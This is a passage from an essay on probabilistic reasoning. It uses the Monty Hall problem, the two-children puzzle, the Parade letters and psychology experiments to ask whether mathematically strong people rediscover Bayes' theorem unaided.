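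Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give a formula that works however the host behaves. Let a be the probability that he opens door 3 and reveals a goat if the car is behind door 1, and b the same probability if the car is behind door 2. If the car is initially equally likely to be behind each of the three doors, the chance of winning by switching is b/(a + b).

| Host's rule | a | b | Chance that switching wins |
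|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random when he can | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the two unchosen doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens one of all three doors at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, and prefers door 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, and prefers door 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

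A host who prefers door 3 opens it in two-thirds of games, and switching then wins half the time. In the other third he has to open door 2, and switching always wins. Someone who always switches therefore still wins two-thirds of all games, but the chance in a particular game depends on which door he opened.

The lesson is to condition on how the evidence came about. The contestant has learned that door 3 hides a goat and that a host following a particular rule opened it. Shafer's demand for a protocol and Falk's three cards illustrate the same point, but here the host's rule affects the best decision as well as the probability.

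### Two children

Yudkowsky tells a story with the same lesson in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008). Someone asked him to imagine meeting a mathematician who mentions that she has two children, at least one of them a boy, and to say how likely it is that both are boys.

In Yudkowsky's version of the puzzle, a mother of two chooses to mention that at least one of her children is a boy. The usual answer for the probability that both are boys is 1/3, but Yudkowsky pointed out that this answer fits a different conversation, in which she says only that she has two children and then answers yes when someone asks whether at least one is a boy. In his version, if she has a boy and a girl, she could equally have said that at least one is a girl, so the likelihood of her remark about a boy is only 1/2.

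| Older and younger child | Prior | Says yes when asked about a boy | Mentions a boy unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, boy | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Boy, girl | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Girl, boy | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Girl, girl | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

If someone asked her, the probability of two boys is 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. If she brought it up herself, it is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

The other person objected that nobody can know how likely the mother was to mention a boy, so it is better to rule out two girls and count the cases that remain. Yudkowsky replied that this still requires a guess, because counting the remaining cases equally assumes that a mother of a boy and a girl would certainly have mentioned the boy. He is right, though his own 1/2 is also an assumption, and if the mother would always mention a son, the answer is 1/3 again.

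People who answer 1/2 in the Monty Hall problem make the same mistake as the objector. They cross out door 3 and count the remaining doors. This method worked for children guessing the colour of a chip after hearing that it was round, because that report was equally probable for every round chip. It fails when the evidence is more probable under some of the remaining possibilities than under others.

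### The letters to *Parade*

The Monty Hall problem had been in print for 15 years when Marilyn vos Savant, famous for a Guinness record for the highest IQ, answered it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers. She told readers to switch, and about 10,000 of them wrote back, including nearly 1,000 with PhDs. Lo Bello (1991) reports in *Ask Marilyn* that 92% of all the letters were against her answer, as were 65% of those from universities.

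We can't infer from these figures how many mathematicians would get the problem wrong, because readers who agreed with the answer had less reason to write, and many people at universities are not mathematicians. *Parade* named twelve of the critics with PhDs, and Lo Bello found five of them in the joint membership list of three American mathematical societies. The letters do show that some highly trained people were confident enough in a wrong answer to state it publicly.

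Lo Bello also worked out what the critics had calculated. They conditioned on there being a goat behind door 3, instead of on the host opening it. A goat is there with probability 2/3, and is certain to be there if the car is behind door 1, so

P(car behind door 1 | goat behind door 3) = 1 × 1/3 / (2/3) = 1/2.

This is a correct use of Bayes' theorem. It would be the right answer for a contestant who had asked, "Is there a goat behind door 3?" and heard "yes". The critics left out part of what the contestant had learned, so knowing the formula better would not have helped them.

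The academics whose letters *Parade* first published argued that each of the two remaining doors must have a probability of 1/2. They didn't complain that the question left out a rule, though one could defend the critics on that ground. The question said that the host knew where the car was, but not that he always had to open a door and reveal a goat. Vos Savant later replied that nothing in the column gave readers a reason to assume anything else. Mueser and Granberg think the gap was real, and point out that on the actual show the host sometimes offered a switch and sometimes didn't.

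People who gave the accepted answer of 2/3, including experts, also often missed that it depends on the rule the host follows. Mueser and Granberg found no published version of an older puzzle with the same structure, about three prisoners and a warden, that fully stated how the warden decides what to say. They count Tierney's front-page *New York Times* report, *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (1991), among the first discussions to recognise that the host's rule matters.

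The most famous doubter was Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians in history. According to Mueser and Granberg, who cite a biography, Erdős insisted that switching made no difference, and had trouble understanding why switching helps even after watching a computer simulation. In Andrew Vázsonyi's account, the simulation convinced Erdős. Both accounts could be true, since a simulation can show that switching wins more often without showing why.

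Computational Complexity (2017), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that several of the writer's colleagues at first thought switching made no difference. The psychologist Walter Herbranson told Scientific American, in *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*, that nearly everyone starts with the wrong intuition, including people with good mathematical training. These anecdotes don't give an error rate for mathematicians, but they show that training doesn't reliably prevent the mistake.

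### What students do

Experiments with students provide better data. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles and reports that 79% to 87% of people in different countries stick with their first door.

Mueser and Granberg tested whether people notice the host's rule by giving 328 undergraduates different versions of the problem. In their first answers, 19% switched when the host always revealed a goat, 18% switched when he opened one of the three doors at random, and 11% switched when the problem didn't give his rule. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. About 80% of the students gave each remaining door a probability of 1/2, which is correct for the random host but not for the one who always reveals a goat.

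Yet some students thought about why the host had opened the door. In later questions, the researchers told them whether he wanted the contestant to win. When his rule was unstated, 30% switched if he was friendly and 11% if he was hostile. When the problem stated his rule fully, his wishes made no real difference, which is also correct. Mueser and Granberg estimate that about a fifth of the students took his motives into account sensibly. These students seem to have partly understood how the evidence arose, even though hardly anyone could give the right probabilities.

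Another difficulty arises before the host does anything. Tubau and colleagues describe a version with three cards, one of them an ace, in which the player takes one card and an opponent keeps the other two. Only about half of undergraduates understood that the opponent has the ace two times in three. Only a quarter could give the probability that at least one of the opponent's cards is not the ace, which is 1 because there is only one ace.

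### What repeated play teaches

In 1995, Donald Granberg and Thad Brown had people play the game 50 times. Players switched more often as they went on, but levelled off after about 20 rounds at roughly two times in three. Few switched every time. Someone who switches in 2/3 of rounds wins 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of them, or 56%, compared with 67% for someone who always switches.

This is called probability matching, and it suggests that the players had noticed how often switching won but did not understand the game. Later experiments are consistent with this. Saenen and colleagues found that practice usually made people switch more, but there was no study in which everyone learned to switch every time, and people still rarely gave the correct probabilities. Pigeons in one experiment learned to switch more often than people did, so learning which choice wins more often doesn't require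 Bayes' theorem.

In *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003), Franco-Watkins and colleagues had students play 30 rounds with cards before giving them the three-door problem. The practice made students more likely to switch but didn't improve their judgments of the probabilities. They still divided the number of prizes by the number of unopened doors. In a related experiment, students who watched an imaginary player win 90% of the time by switching then switched in fewer than half of their own games. Students who saw the player win 90% of the time by sticking always kept their first choice.

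People stick with their first door partly because of regret. They feel worse about losing the car by switching than by sticking, and afterwards they overestimate how often switching lost. This can explain why someone who believes the doors are equally good prefers to stick, but not why they believe that.

Some players did notice that switching won more often, and decided that the computer program must favour it. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the results alone can't show whether the program is rigged or the player's reasoning is wrong. Suppose a player switches 45 times and wins 30. These results are about 13 times as probable if switching wins 2/3 of the time as if it wins half the time. But switching could win 2/3 of the time either because the program is rigged or because the game is fair and the player has misjudged the odds. A player who is very sure of the reasoning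 will suspect the program, and only an explanation of why switching wins can settle the matter.

### What explanation adds

Krauss and Wang (2003), in *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem*, changed how they presented the problem. They asked students to imagine being the host, to consider where the car might be, and to count how many times out of three switching would win. They also didn't say which door the host opened, which makes the problem mathematically easier. If the contestant learns only that the host revealed a goat somewhere, this was certain to happen wherever the car was, so the probability that the car is behind door 1 stays at 1/3 even if the host has a favourite door.

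With the standard wording, 3% of students gave a correct justification for switching. With the new wording, 39% did. In another experiment, Krauss and Wang trained students who had all failed to give a mathematically correct solution. Those who learned an explanation based on counts, or on listing the possible arrangements, did better on the three prisoners problem and on a game with four doors. (With four doors, the contestant's door keeps its 1/4 after the host reveals a goat, and each of the two others has 3/8.)

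Reading two versions of the problem side by side, rather than one after the other, also helped students decide when to switch. In the study, which Saenen and colleagues describe, one host always revealed a goat and the other opened a door only if the contestant had already picked the car. Teachers could do the same with the host who knows where the car is and the one who has forgotten.

In these studies, students with weaker mathematical skills reasoned correctly more often when the problem encouraged them to think in counts, while the format didn't matter for stronger students. Tubau and colleagues note that the problem still confuses many people who are very good with numbers. Most participants were ordinary undergraduates, so the experiments are weak evidence about professional mathematicians.

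### Three kinds of rediscovery

Whether strong mathematicians find Bayes' theorem for themselves depends on what counts as finding it. They might derive the formula once they know one exists, solve a problem that calls for the formula without using it, or habitually update their beliefs by asking how probable each new piece of information was under each hypothesis. They could do any one of these without the others, and the available evidence is much better for some than for others.

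### Deriving the formula

One forum user reported deriving the theorem while trying to find the answer to a question. To work it out, the user made up a simple example about going outside in the rain, and imagined simulating a day with dice. One roll decides whether it is raining. If it is, another roll decides whether the user goes out, with the chance set at P(outside|raining). The rolls are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied:

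P(outside and raining) = P(outside|raining) × P(raining).

The user then saw that starting with going outside instead gives P(raining|outside) × P(outside) for the same probability. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing gives Bayes' theorem.

This is a good derivation, and it includes an argument for the multiplication rule, which many textbooks get by rearranging a definition. But the user had seen the theorem before, without understanding or memorising it. The user also knew the notation P(A|B) and that one can't just multiply the probabilities of dependent events. The report is therefore evidence that someone can rebuild the formula from a few remembered pieces.

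The notation alone helps considerably. P(A|B) and P(B|A) look like the same kind of thing with the letters swapped, so a reader is more likely to look for a connection. Bayes, who had no such notation, gave a separate argument for each order of events. Students who worked out the arithmetic from bars also had help, because the worksheet specified which quantities to find. A strong student who knows the notation and has a reason to connect the two probabilities can probably derive the formula in minutes, but this is little evidence that the same student would have thought to look for it.

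### Solving a problem without the formula

A screening problem gives the question and all the numbers, so a solver doesn't need to know that a theorem exists. Some people do solve such problems without it, like the student in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's research who cut up a beam. If mathematical strength were enough, strong groups should nearly always solve them.

Fenwick and colleagues report that students at elite universities such as MIT are more accurate than other groups and neglect base rates less, but their accuracy is still not close to 100%. One of the studies they cite is Krynski and Tenenbaum's cyst experiment, in which only 16% of participants solved the usual version. In the German trial, good school mathematics grades made only a small difference before the courses began. Elite students may also have had more lessons in probability, so their advantage doesn't necessarily mean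 they worked out Bayesian reasoning for themselves.

*Base rate neglect in computer science education* (Mike and Hazzan, 2022) tested people taking introductory machine learning courses. In their problem, a program detects photos of lions. It never misses a lion, but it mistakes 5% of other photos for lions. Only one photo in 1,000 shows a lion, so when the program reports one, the probability that it is right is about 2%. Of 98 people, 39% chose the correct answer and 32% chose 95%.

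That is about twice the success rate of the Harvard doctors and students who tried a similar problem in 1978, but Mike and Hazzan offered seven answers to choose from, while the Harvard question was open-ended. More than half of those who were right explained their answer with Bayes' rule. Recognising when to use a rule they had learned is an achievement, but they had not rediscovered it. About half the group were undergraduates in computer science, data science or electrical engineering, and the rest were schoolteachers of computer science or researchers in the social sciences and digital humanities.

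In a second group of 153 people, 50% solved the lion problem and 58% solved a version about diseased tomato plants that used counts. These people had both questions, and Mike and Hazzan suggest that the easier one helped them with the other. (Mike and Hazzan make a slip of their own when they explain a similar problem with 1 true positive and 50 false ones. They give the answer as 50/(50 + 1), where it should be 1/(50 + 1).)

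Medical students did much better in a study by Kunzelmann and colleagues, which Fenwick and colleagues describe. They solved 73% of problems when a double tree showed probabilities and 70% when a net diagram did, compared with 80% when the diagrams showed counts. But the diagrams already contained the relevant numbers, so students had to find and interpret the right ones but did not have to set up the calculation. The researchers suggest that medical students do well because their training has taught them to distinguish the probability of disease after a positive test from the other probabilities in the problem.

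Fenwick and colleagues argue that experts in general succeed this way, by using tools they have learned. These include the theorem itself, likelihood ratios, tables and trees, ways of finding the right group to divide by, causal explanations, and ways of turning a written problem into mathematics. With enough practice, an expert could picture a tree without drawing it, which would explain how experts solve problems that give only probabilities.

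The argument also applies to people who have never studied the theorem. Fenwick and colleagues think that when such people solve a problem stated in probabilities, they most likely combine tools they learned for other purposes, such as multiplication and two-by-two tables. They compare this to a child who can't yet multiply 3 by 5 but can add 5 + 5 + 5. If so, people sometimes work out a solution themselves, but using methods they were taught.

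This is plausible, but the evidence on experts is still thin. Fenwick and colleagues write that mathematically trained experts can be highly accurate even on difficult problems stated in probabilities, but as of August 2026 their data were in an unpublished manuscript. They also accept that nobody has explained how people choose among their tools, and they propose having experts think aloud while solving problems. Until someone does this, it will be unclear whether experts reach correct answers with the formula, a mental picture or a shortcut.

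### Updating as a habit

The Monty Hall letters are mainly evidence about habits. Many of the academics who wrote in could presumably have proved Bayes' theorem, but they didn't consider how probable the host's action was under each hypothesis. Unlike a screening problem, the Monty Hall problem doesn't state those likelihoods, so the solver has to realise that they matter and work them out from the host's rule. Someone in the habit of updating would do this without a prompt.

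This evidence is also limited, because a person may update sensibly in their own work and still get a puzzle wrong when it is designed to mislead. Mueser and Granberg argue that sticking is often reasonable in real life, because someone who knows more than we do may have a reason for offering us a different deal. And when information comes from a source that doesn't depend on our choice, the remaining options do keep their relative chances. About a quarter of the students who compared the puzzle to a real decision mentioned changing an answer in a multiple-choice exam.

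Yudkowsky's story is the closest thing here to a report of someone updating spontaneously. He writes that he solved the two-children puzzle with Bayes' rule before he thought of himself as a Bayesian, and that as far as he can tell he was born that way. But he isn't sure whether he already knew the rule's name, so he had evidently either met the rule somewhere or worked it out, and he can't say which. He also says he remembers the episode only dimly.

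Yudkowsky found Bayes' rule obvious but kept treating it as one useful tool among many. He came to see probability theory as a set of laws for all reasoning only after reading psychologists' research on biases and *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. This is one person's account, and Yudkowsky went on to teach the subject, so we can't infer from it what usually happens.

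### Why a direct test is hard to run

None of these studies directly tests whether people can rediscover the theorem unaided. That would require people who are strong in mathematics but have never seen the theorem or the tools for deriving it. Such people are hard to find because mathematically strong students have usually had the most lessons. By the time they can follow a proof, many have drawn probability trees at school, and some have seen the theorem and forgotten it, as the forum user had.

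Asking participants whether they know Bayes' theorem doesn't solve the problem. Someone can honestly say no and still know how to multiply along the branches of a tree, and would then only have to work out an addition and a division. The Korean medical students with "no earlier class" may have been in this position. Fenwick and colleagues go further, arguing that the untrained human mind does not exist, since even reading the problem takes years of education. Very young children have had less teaching, but they also know too little mathematics for a study of them to show how much mathematical strength helps.

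The instructions can also reveal too much. Researchers who ask for a formula that connects P(A|B) and P(B|A) tell participants what to look for. Those who provide a base rate and two error rates show which numbers matter, and those who ask for a probability before and after some evidence suggest that it should change. Bayes and Laplace had none of these prompts. Their predecessors went a long time without finding the theorem, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in thinking to ask the question.

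Researchers could still run a partial test. They could recruit able pupils just before their first lessons in probability, record which tools they already have, and give them problems in which they must ask for the information they need. For example, they could tell a pupil about a positive test and see whether the pupil asks how common the disease is, or how often healthy people test positive. They could then ask the pupils for a general rule. Weeks later, they could present a different kind of evidence, such as a host opening a door, and see whether the pupils ask similar questions without a reminder.
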